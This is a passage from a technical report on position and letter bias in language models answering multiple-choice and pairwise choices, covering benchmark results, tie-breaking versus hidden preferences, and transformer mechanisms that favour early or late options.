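| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
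| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

In the table, the smallest model shows far more position bias than the rest, but from 8 billion parameters upwards the average gaps lie between 3.8 and 8.2 points and show no steady trend. Qwen3-235B has a larger average gap than Qwen3-32B, and the newer DeepSeek-V4 does slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2. These results support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up significantly reduces position bias.

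The prompt made at least as much difference. When the models answered immediately, worked examples greatly widened the gap for three of them, perhaps because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly spread. Step-by-step reasoning without examples narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and widened it slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. With examples, reasoning narrowed the gap for every model except GPT-5.2.

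These results are for English. Li and colleagues also tested Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with step-by-step reasoning and about 1,400 questions in each language. Gaps of around two points could be chance in a sample that size, but many were much larger:

- GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.
- Qwen3-32B stayed below 4 points in every language except Arabic, where its gap was 29.5.
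- Qwen3-30B went from 3.4 points in English to 27.5 in Japanese.
- DeepSeek-V4 was the most stable, with at most 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

The hardest language varied between models, so a small gap in English is a poor guide to the gap in another language. The problem persisted even though all the models used written reasoning.

An isolated large gap may also come from how the tester collects the answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied models that watch a video and choose among answers proposed by another model. Qwen3.5-27B first appeared to favour option A on two of the tests, but a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off some of its responses. This is more likely to happen when a model writes out long reasoning. With a higher limit and a better method for extracting answers, the model slightly avoided A instead, a swing of 8.0 points on one test and 5.0 on the other.

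The claim that models with a built-in thinking mode are nearly immune is based on tests of two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2 more stable. DeepSeek-V4 was already very stable with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so thinking mode could add little, and the model's accuracy fell with thinking mode on. Both tests used questions with a correct answer, unlike the portfolio task described earlier, where asking for an explanation strengthened the position preferences.

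*Selecting or Solving?* also gives results for two newer frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. Neither favoured the first option once the researchers allowed for which answers were on offer, but both still tended to avoid the last. On a test with six options, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the last one 1.6 points less often than it was correct, and Muse Spark 0.6 points less often. On a test with five options, Muse Spark's shortfall was 4.6 points. The much weaker Phi-3.5-Vision chose the first of the six options 4.3 points more often than it was correct, and the last 7.5 points less often.

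The effects in frontier models are small, but models disfavoured the last option in 21 of 22 combinations of model and test. When Ovcharov's test hid the questions, most models disfavoured the *first* option instead, so a tendency that most models share on one task may not carry over to another.

### Decision models that answer in a single pass

Some systems that choose from lists cannot reason in writing. Laya, the decision model examined in *Maya a1*, reads the question and all the options once and gives each option a single score. It has 421 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested.

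The model Laya answered 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options, seeing every rotation of the shorter lists and six random orderings of the longest. Reordering the options changed its choice on 25.8% of the questions. Its accuracy differed by 10.1 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. A version trained further on this kind of decision changed its choice on 12.5% of the questions, and a multilingual version did so on 19.2%.

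Most of the flips occurred when Laya was unsure. The flip rate was 54% in the third of questions where it was least confident, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the top third. Language mattered for the same reason. The flip rate was 19.7% on English questions but 85% on Bengali ones, which this mainly English version could barely handle and answered less accurately than guessing would.

A stable model can still be inaccurate, though. On support tickets written in JSON, a data format, Laya changed its answer when the options were reordered on only 6.6% of the questions, but it was right only two thirds of the time. It often gave the same wrong answer in every order.

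Laya is only loosely comparable with ordinary language models, because it is smaller and can't reason in writing, and either difference could make it less stable. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the questions and decided the correct answers, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with Qwen, but the flip rates don't depend on which answers were marked correct.

### Why a right answer can hide the preference

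Most of the evidence that newer models are stable comes from exam questions, where high accuracy limits how much instability a test can show. It caps both the flip rate and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. If a model's accuracy averages 97% over the four positions, that gap can't exceed 12 points, however strongly the model prefers one position on questions it can't answer.

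The additive model shows why. Suppose a model gives the first position a bonus of 1.0. If the right answer has a scaled advantage of 4 over its rival, it wins 99% of the time when listed first and 95% when listed second. At temperature zero it wins in either position, so the swap test doesn't detect the bias. In the earlier example the advantage was only 0.4, so the same bonus decided every choice.

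The results on real choices are consistent with this pattern. Buchanan and Foster found that position mainly affected choices between portfolios that the model valued about equally. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first product in 56% of all trials, but in about 65% of trials where the products were closely matched.

DeepSeek-V4's results differed widely between the two kinds of test. Li and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 1.5 points on MMLU when the model reasoned step by step in English. In Ovcharov's test, which hid the questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time and A 2%. The tests also differed in language and prompt, so hiding the questions may not account for the whole difference. Still, such a strong preference could not have been predicted from the small gap on MMLU.

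A model may also use the content and still depend heavily on position. Ovcharov checked this by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, again with the question hidden. If a model ignored the content, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given position would equal the rate at which it chose that position. The four accuracies would then add up to 1, whichever positions it preferred. A sum above 1 means that the content had some influence.

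For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the sum was 1.43, so it identified some correct answers, but its accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct answer came first to 65% when it came last. For GPT-5.6 the sum was 2.01, and accuracy stayed close to 50% wherever the correct answer was placed, with a range of 8.5 points. A recent model that has to guess can therefore do so without strongly favouring any position.

Guessing about a hidden question is different from choosing between equally good options. The newest model that Yin and colleagues tested on such choices, Claude 4 Sonnet (released in 2025), picked the second of two dark colours 98% of the time.

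## Breaking ties and overriding preferences

When Claude 4 Sonnet picks the second of two dark colours almost every time, it may have no preference between them, so that position only breaks a tie. Or it may slightly prefer one, in which case position overrides that preference whenever the preferred colour comes first. Yin and colleagues call this second case distortion. They consider tie-breaking fairly harmless, but distortion can lead a model to pick the option it likes less.

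Here, a model is indifferent between two options when they have the same value to it, so it would choose each half the time if position and label had no effect. The table shows how often the model chooses X at three sizes of X's scaled advantage over Y, with the same first-place bonus of 1.0 as in the earlier example.

| X's advantage | Temperature 0, X first | Temperature 0, X second | Temperature 1, X first | Temperature 1, X second | Temperature 1, both orders |
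|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 60% | 76% |

At temperature zero, an indifferent model and a model with a small preference for X give the same answers. The preference shows only at temperature 1, where the second model chooses X 58% of the time, averaged over the two orders.

### The letter A as a neutral answer

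One view is that order effects mostly show that a model is indifferent between the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 models fit a consistent set of values. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two outcomes, labeled A and B, it would prefer. They presented the outcomes in both orders, usually asking ten times per prompt at temperature 1. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it, choosing the utilities that best predicted the model's choices.

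On pairs where neither outcome clearly won in both orders, GPT-4o often answered "A" regardless of order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model with no preference, when forced to name a letter, expresses its indifference by defaulting to one letter.

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. The amount clearly affected its choice, and $3,000 may be close to the point where it has no preference between the two.

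A fixed bonus for "A" would produce the same pattern, though. GPT-4o would answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference in value between the car and the sum was smaller than the bonus. More money is better than less, so it can be exactly indifferent at only one sum. If it also answered "A" both times at $4,000, it would have a preference in at least one of the two cases that its answers didn't show, unless it has no definite ranking of the car against a whole range of sums, which Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap. Three sums are too few to show how wide the range is.

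Their second piece of evidence is that averaging answers over both orders made the utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. They call this strong evidence for the indifference reading. The result does show that order effects don't erase the underlying ranking. But averaging should help whenever a model favours a letter for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, whether it is indifferent between them or slightly prefers one.

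The third is that larger models more often choose the same outcome in both orders. This fits the idea that larger models have fewer ties, but in the additive model it would also happen if the scale grew while the lean towards a letter stayed the same.

### Neutrality that depends on the setup

If a model repeated a letter because it had a settled lack of preference, the repetition should not depend much on how the tester accesses the model. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested this with 18 dilemmas between competing values, posed in Korean. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times in each order. The table shows the number of dilemmas for which a model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

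| Model | Through a command-line or budget-limited client | Developer interface, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 of 18 | not available | 4 of 18 |

A model that answered at random would repeat its most common letter on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas, so these models show no clear letter preference once they can reason. Their choices also became much more one-sided. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on an index that is 0 when every dilemma splits evenly and 1 when the model always picks the same side.

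This makes it risky to treat a repeated letter as a sign of lasting neutrality. It doesn't prove that the model had a preference all along, because reasoning may create a preference rather than uncover one. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given with reasoning are the model's true values. Reasoning also can't explain the whole change, because Opus 4.8 already repeated its letter less often when it was run outside the command-line client with reasoning still off.

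A more direct approach is to let the model say that it is neutral. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper by Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues that shares its title with the earlier work on letter tokens, did this with 24 models. When comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing, and they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Forced choices between values may therefore often hide the lack of a clear preference, though "Depends" could also mean that the model needs more context.

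*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding a neutral option rarely changed the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Models did use the option, but when they chose another answer, their choices resembled those in the forced version. A neutral option can thus show how often a model abstains without much changing its measured preferences. To test whether always answering "A" reflects indifference, one would need to check whether models choose the neutral answer on those same pairs when it is available.

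When judges can't declare a tie, the number of real ties can be impossible to recover. In simulations for *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for combining human and model judgments, the estimated share of ties was still about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 forced choices. The error disappeared when the simulated judges could declare a tie.

### Robust and fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues use temperature to separate ties from hidden preferences. They show a model two options, *a* and *b*, equally often in each order and count how often it chooses *a* overall. Comparing the share at temperatures 0 and 1 gives three classes:

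| Class | Share of *a* at temperature 0 | Share of *a* at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for *a* | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for *a* | about 50% | above 50% |
| Indifference | about 50% | 50% |

In the earlier example, an advantage of 1.4 is a robust preference, and an advantage of 0.4 is a fragile one. A fragile preference is real, but the order of the options overrides it at temperature zero.

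They applied this test to 12 pairs of colours, one for each combination of three models and four quality tiers. At temperature zero, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time on every pair. They then collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1. One colour won significantly more often than the other on eight of the 12 pairs. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time and, for a child's room, Black over Hot Pink 61% of the time. Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time.

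With 12 tests, one or two could easily reach significance by chance. Five of the eight colour results remain significant after a strict correction for this, so at least some of the hidden preferences are real. In a similar test of 12 résumé pairs, five showed a significant preference, and four of those remain significant after the correction. Because all these pairs were close, the figures don't measure how common distortion is in ordinary choices.

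### Is a slight tilt a preference?

A 54% share is arguably too small to call a preference. On nine of the 12 colour pairs, the more popular colour won between 51% and 56% of the time. Two different options will almost never get exactly equal logits, so with enough answers nearly every pair would count as a fragile preference and almost none as indifference. The share needed for significance falls from about 54% with 600 answers to 50.4% with 60,000.

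The boundary between the two classes therefore depends partly on how many trials the tester runs. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a share very close to 50% is hard to classify. The size of the preference is more informative than whether it passes a significance test.

But the share at temperature 1 understates the size of a preference when position has a strong effect. Suppose a model picks the first colour 98% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did with Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue. Only 2% of its choices go to the second place, so neither colour can win more than 52% of the time overall, however strongly the model prefers it. In general, the preferred option's share can exceed 50% by at most the share of choices that go to the less favoured place.

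The additive model gives a rough estimate of what each preference would look like without the position bonus:

| Model and colours | First-named colour chosen | Preferred colour chosen | Highest share possible | Estimated share without position bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow | 89% | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Pale Linen over Oyster | 20% | 64% | 70% | 74% |
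| Claude 3 Haiku, Black over Hot Pink | 15% | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, Hot Pink over Burgundy | 16% | 65% | 66% | 87% |

(The last estimate is especially uncertain. The first-named shares come from only 100 answers per pair, and a change of a few points there would shift it a lot.)

A moderate preference of about two to one can thus produce a tilt to 56%. The same reasoning weakens the evidence for indifference. In the main résumé tests, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second of two weak résumés essentially every time at temperature 1, and in the re-test each weak résumé was chosen half the time. This is indifference by the definition above, but such a strong position effect could have hidden even a sizeable preference. Detecting one would take a higher temperature or direct access to the logits.

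The models answered the colour question by naming a colour, so a preference for Hot Pink could reflect how readily a model writes those words rather than how well it thinks the colour suits a child's room. The résumé test largely avoids this problem because each résumé appeared equally often under each of two names. The largest preference in that test was 66%, for one of two mediocre résumés shown to Llama 3 8B.

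Even a fragile preference can matter in practice. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first outweighed several percentage points of expected return.

### Choosing between two copies of the same portfolio

With real options, a tester can only estimate whether a model is indifferent. Buchanan and Foster removed the doubt with their identical-portfolio check, which paired each of 170 portfolios with itself. They scored the results with a reflexivity index:

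R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. The index is 1 when both letters are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. Excluding answers that are neither letter, the index equals twice the share of the less likely letter. At temperature 1, this is 2 / (1 + e^g), where g is the absolute difference between the logits of "A" and "B".

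Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the 12 models tested, 0.836, meaning that it gave its favoured letter about 58% of the probability. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.000, so they gave the same letter almost every time. All 12 models scored a perfect 1.000 on pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. A model can evidently lean strongly towards one letter and still choose well when the options clearly differ.

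The index can also be used to compare a model's lean when the portfolios are identical with its average bonus when they differ. The two would match if the bonus were constant.

| Model | Reflexivity index | Lean on identical portfolios, in log-odds | Average bonus on different portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
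| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 7.7 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | more than 10 | −0.57 |

(The lean is the gap g that corresponds to the average index. It ignores direction, and the true average gap is at least this large.)

In six of the seven models, the lean was larger when the portfolios were identical, often many times larger. A fixed bonus can't explain this difference. It is some of the best evidence for the indifference reading, since it suggests that many models fall back on a default letter when the options are the same. But a list with two identical options may look like a mistake, and a model might respond to it differently than to two different options that are about equally good.

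The scores are also sensitive to wording, so a single score is not a fixed property of the model. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral 3 8B's index rose from 0.088 to 0.725. When they rephrased the instructions in neutral terms, Gemma 2 9B's index fell from 0.797 to 0.173.

### The influence of position on harder choices

The choices that people would actually delegate lie between identical portfolios and clearly unequal ones. Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs of portfolios into three types and showed each pair in both orders to the seven open-weight models. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times, and measured how strongly it preferred one portfolio after removing the effect of position.

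| Type of pair | Same position chosen both times | Range across models | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on return and risk | 0% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4% to 20% | 4.2 |
| Equal value by the model's estimated utility | 42% | 27% to 59% | 1.8 |

The result in the first row held in all 1,260 comparisons. Position had more influence when the preference was weaker, which the additive model predicts even if the bonus is constant. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of search results, where models declared more ties as the comparisons got harder but were usually right when they expressed a clear preference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also reports that position bias in judge models is strongest when the answers are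 close in quality.

The bonus also changes with the difficulty of the choice. Buchanan and Foster sorted randomly drawn pairs by how hard they expected the choice to be and divided them into thirds. The average bonus differed between the highest and lowest thirds by only 0.07 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.90 for Gemma 2 9B, which is more than Gemma's overall average bonus.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain why a model's bonus varies. For Qwen 3 8B, the thirds differed by 0.37, far less than the earlier difference of about 1.3 between two sets of pairs. The quality of the options may also matter. Qwen 3 14B's preference for the first position weakened as the average risk of the two portfolios rose, much as Yin and colleagues' models moved away from the first option as quality fell.

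The counts in the appendix of Buchanan and Foster's paper show that position decided one in seven choices between return and risk, and so changed which investment the client ended up with. This conflicts with the paper's main text, which says that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, and that the bias has no economic consequence because the client ends up with the same portfolio either way.

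Options that tie in a model's valuation may still differ in value to the client. A model may assign equal value to a safe portfolio and a risky one, but a client close to retirement has good reason to care which one it picks. Always breaking ties the same way can also do harm. If a model always picks the first of several equally good job candidates, the benefit goes to whoever is listed first, whereas a random choice would give each candidate an equal chance.

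### Why the studies disagree

All three studies are consistent with order mattering most when a model values the options about equally. The best evidence comes from the portfolios, where Buchanan and Foster varied the difference in value directly.

Studies disagree about what it means when a model gives the same letter or picks the same position in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a 50–50 preference, while Yin and colleagues found a hidden preference in most of their colour pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from the number of answers. Ten answers per order are too few to detect a 56% share in a single pair, so a small preference looks like a tie.

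Both interpretations can be right for different pairs. Models seem to have a default answer for real ties, but that default can also hide a modest preference. When a model answers "A" in both orders at temperature zero, we can safely conclude that the difference in value is smaller than the model's bonus for answering "A" on that pair. Whether the difference is negligible depends on how large the bonus is.

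## Where the bias arises inside the model

The additive model treats the bonus for a position or a letter as given. Following how a language model computes its answer helps explain where that bonus comes from. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer updates all the vectors. The logits for the next token, including those of "A" and "B", come from the last token's vector after the final layer.

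### How order enters the computation

Tokens exchange information only through attention. For each token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get a set of weights, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, write the step for all tokens at once:

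H = [softmax(Q_PE K_PEᵀ / √d) ⊙ 1_causal] V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each vector. Two parts of the equation depend on order:

- The causal mask, 1_causal, sets the weight of every later token to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. (In practice, models apply the mask before the softmax, so that the remaining weights add up to 1.)
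- The position encoding, PE, changes queries and keys according to each token's place. The most common kind, RoPE, rotates them by an angle proportional to the place, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

The rest of the transformer performs the same calculation on a token whatever its position. This includes the feed-forward networks, which process each token's vector separately.

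In the radiator question, moving "heat" from first to last lets its vectors incorporate information from the other three options and puts it closer to the final token. Reordering can therefore change both how the model represents an option and how strongly the final token attends to it.

If all order information were removed, a transformer couldn't tell which letter belongs to which option. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor position encodings gives the same result however its tokens are shuffled. Wang and colleagues instead remove order between documents but keep it within each one, and prove that the output then no longer depends on the documents' order.

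### How depth favours early tokens

The mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. An early token can influence the last token directly and through every token in between. Suppose that each of four tokens draws equally on itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each one contributes to the fourth token's vector.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
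|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share tends to 100% as the number of layers t grows, even when the attention weights are unequal and depend on content. The share of any later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof relies on softmax never giving a permitted token a weight of exactly zero.

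Two other attention masks also concentrate influence at the start of the sequence. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, influence still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If all tokens can attend to an opening block, influence converges on that block, and every token in it retains some influence.

The theorems assume that the matrices producing queries and keys, and the product of the value matrices, stay bounded in size. They also apply to a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, which in real models carry each token's vector past the attention step.

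Position encodings can pull the other way. One type, the decay mask, subtracts a fixed amount m from the match between two tokens for each step of distance between them. In a single layer, the weight at distance x then falls roughly as e^(−mx). Over t layers, Wu and colleagues show, the influence is roughly proportional to

(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx)

The first factor, which comes from the number of paths between the two tokens, grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Influence peaks at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1). With 32 layers, that is about 49 tokens back for m = 0.5 and 304 tokens back for m = 0.1. Doubling the number of layers doubles this distance, so depth favours early tokens, whereas stronger decay favours recent ones.

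RoPE produces a similar trade-off with a much weaker pull toward recent tokens. The proof assumes that the model uses only the slowest rotations. Urrutia and colleagues found that this is only partly true in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. Attention units that select tokens by content mostly used slow rotations, but those that select by position used faster ones. The theorem may therefore not apply to the units that matter most for position bias.

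Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on data in which the relevant item was equally likely to appear in any position. They tested the networks on pairs of identical items, so only position could affect the choice. Deeper networks favoured the earlier item more, and both encodings weakened this preference.

### Why the last tokens matter too

Taken literally, the main theorem implies that only the first token should influence a very deep model's output. This doesn't happen in real models, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added residual connections to the theory. These help recent tokens keep their influence, often producing a U shape in which the beginning and end of the text matter more than the middle. The paper compared the theory's predictions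 with measured influence in ten trained models. The predicted influence was misplaced by an average of 62% of the text's length when the theory left out residual connections, and by 9% when it included them.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U shape in untrained networks with random weights. Switching RoPE off made almost no difference. A trained version of the same model, Qwen2-0.5B, kept the overall shape but also had sharp local peaks.

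Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributed to the next word at each layer of four models. In deeper layers, recent positions contributed more and early positions less. This seems to contradict the idea that depth favours early tokens, but by the late layers, the last token's vector already contains information from earlier words. A late layer can therefore depend almost entirely on the last position even if the first words strongly affected that vector.

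### From the chosen option to a letter

To answer from a lettered list, a model has to match the option it has chosen to its letter, a step known as symbol binding. If the model does this poorly, its answers can understate what it knows. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 26% of the time when scored by letter and 32% when scored by the text of the option. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68% and 65%.

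*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, January 2026) suggests that models choose an option first and then bind it to its letter. The study tested two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, on school science questions and a simple task about colours. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. A probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only from later layers at the answer cue just before the letter.

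The researchers then shuffled the letters but left the options in place, without retraining the probes. After the last option, the probes' predictions still matched the position of the correct option rather than its new letter. Close to the answer, they matched the new letter. This is good evidence that the model represents the option it selects by its place in the list before it represents the letter.

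A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues tested whether the model uses it with activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. They copied the signal for "this option is correct" so that it marked a different option, then measured the effect on the letter's logit on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full match with the other run). The scores in two versions of the test were 0.87 and 0.75 for Llama and 0.45 and 0.38 for Qwen, so the signals for individual options do affect the answer.

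Copying the signal for the overall winner, however, had almost no effect at the end of the list and a strong effect only at the last token before the letter. The winner that a probe can read after the list may therefore be a by-product of the decision rather than what controls the answer.

Earlier studies identified some of the parts of models that produce the answer letter. Each attention layer has several parallel units called heads. In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues found 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. Some heads, called content gatherers, bring information from the text of the correct option to the final token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to select the matching letter and raise its logit.

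*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar process in three smaller open-weight models. In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, a single head in layer 24 was mainly responsible for encoding the answer. Later layers raised the logit of that answer's letter.

### Two places where a bias could enter

A position bias could arise while the model evaluates the options. Wong and colleagues found that the vectors at each option's letter also reflected whether the previous option was correct. The first option has no option before it, and its vectors looked different from the rest. Carrying forward judgments about earlier options in this way could favour those options. That would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that models often keep an early preference when the correct answer appears later.

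A label bias could enter during binding. Besides the correct-letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that attended mostly to one letter, whichever answer was correct. Most of the 13 feed-forward layers also strongly raised the scores of only one or two letters. If these contributions don't cancel out, they raise one letter's score for reasons unrelated to the options.

Unusual labels make binding harder. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labeled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the list, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. In Chinchilla, the main features used by the correct-letter heads worked only partly with random letters. When binding is weaker, the content of the options has less effect on which symbol the model chooses, which may be why rare symbols often increased the bias in the experiments by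 Alzahrani and colleagues.

### Training as a source of bias

Some letter preferences probably come from ordinary text, where "A" is also a word that often begins sentences. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) examined GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019 that strongly favours "A", and traced part of the preference to specific vectors in the feed-forward layers. In the smallest model, these vectors also raised the scores of words such as "The", "This" and "It". Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise suggest that the frequency of "A" in training text may explain why Qwen 2.5 1.5B leans towards it in layer 20, before the preference evens out. Word frequency can't explain why other models prefer B, C or D.

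Uneven answer keys are another possible source. If B is correct more often than the other letters in the training questions, choosing B when unsure improves the model's score. The keys were fairly even in the training sets that Li and Gao used. Each of the five letters was correct on about 20% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, and A's share in ARC was about 5 percentage points below the others.

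When models write the questions, the correct answers are spread less evenly across the letters. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Llama models most often put the correct answer at A on two of the three tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to use B, and nearly all models underused D. Training on such questions could pass on this skew. When Ovcharov hid the questions, Llama 3.1 8B mostly chose A and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly chose B, matching the letters their model families tended to favor when writing questions. This match is suggestive, but it covers only two models, and an existing preference for a letter could produce both patterns.

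The order of options in training can matter even when the options have no letter labels. *Maya a1* reports that the training scripts for the decision model Laya keep options in their original order by default, and that a comment in the code warns this can teach the model to prefer certain positions. According to another comment, the scores of five identical options differed by up to 3.59. If these scores are logits, the best-placed option has odds of up to about 36 to 1 over the worst-placed one.

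To test the effect of skewed data, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences in which the relevant item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while a network with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning. The U shape in accuracy did not appear when the relevant item was spread evenly across positions in the training data. Training can create a position bias, but the architecture limits which biases a network learns easily.

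Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. Five examples greatly widened Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy gap and reversed LLaMA-30B's avoidance of C. A tester could check whether the letters in the examples are responsible by keeping the same examples but rotating which letter is correct.

### What the architecture leaves unexplained

Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B have similar designs, including a causal mask and RoPE. With the question hidden, Llama nearly always chose A, while Ministral almost never did. A bias caused by the design they share can't explain such different choices. It also can't explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy gap was much larger in Chinese than in English, since the architecture was the same for both languages.

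The theorems also concern the first token of the whole prompt, which usually belongs to an instruction rather than the first option. A short list near the end of the prompt may have options that differ little in influence. If the U shape applied within the list, it would favour the first or last option, but GPT-4o-mini usually chose the middle of three mediocre résumés.

Attention does not reliably predict a model's choice in long lists either. In a test with scientific papers, Lin and colleagues found that models mostly chose early options, even though the distribution of attention over the list varied widely.

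It is harder to rule out that the architecture causes the effect of quality, because giving an option more influence can make it less attractive. Suppose a model scores each option as better or worse than some baseline, and the first option's score counts for 20% more. Two good options that each score +1 then count as +1.2 and +1.0, so the first wins. Two poor options that each score −1 count as −1.2 and −1.0, so the second wins. This would produce the reversal that Yin and colleagues observed, and it fits their idea of a learned baseline. However, the architecture alone doesn't provide the baseline or the scores.

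### Links shown by intervention

The most direct evidence that an internal component causes a biased choice comes from GPT-2. On questions where "A" was wrong, GPT-2 Large answered "A" at least 97% of the time. When Li and Gao edited the vectors that favoured "A", accuracy rose to more than 70% on average across the GPT-2 models and datasets. This shows that the vectors help to cause the "A" answers, but not that the edited models judge the options better in general. The test included only questions where "A" was wrong, so almost any edit that suppressed "A" could raise accuracy.

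The best intervention on the causal mask used a task that involves finding information rather than choosing between options. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, asked Mistral 7B to look up one of 50 key–value pairs. They changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the target pair could attend only to itself, roughly as if it came first. Layers 15 to 20 then gave the target more attention, and accuracy rose wherever the pair was in the list. A target in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. The mask in the later layers was unchanged, so the effect must have reached them through the hidden-state vectors.

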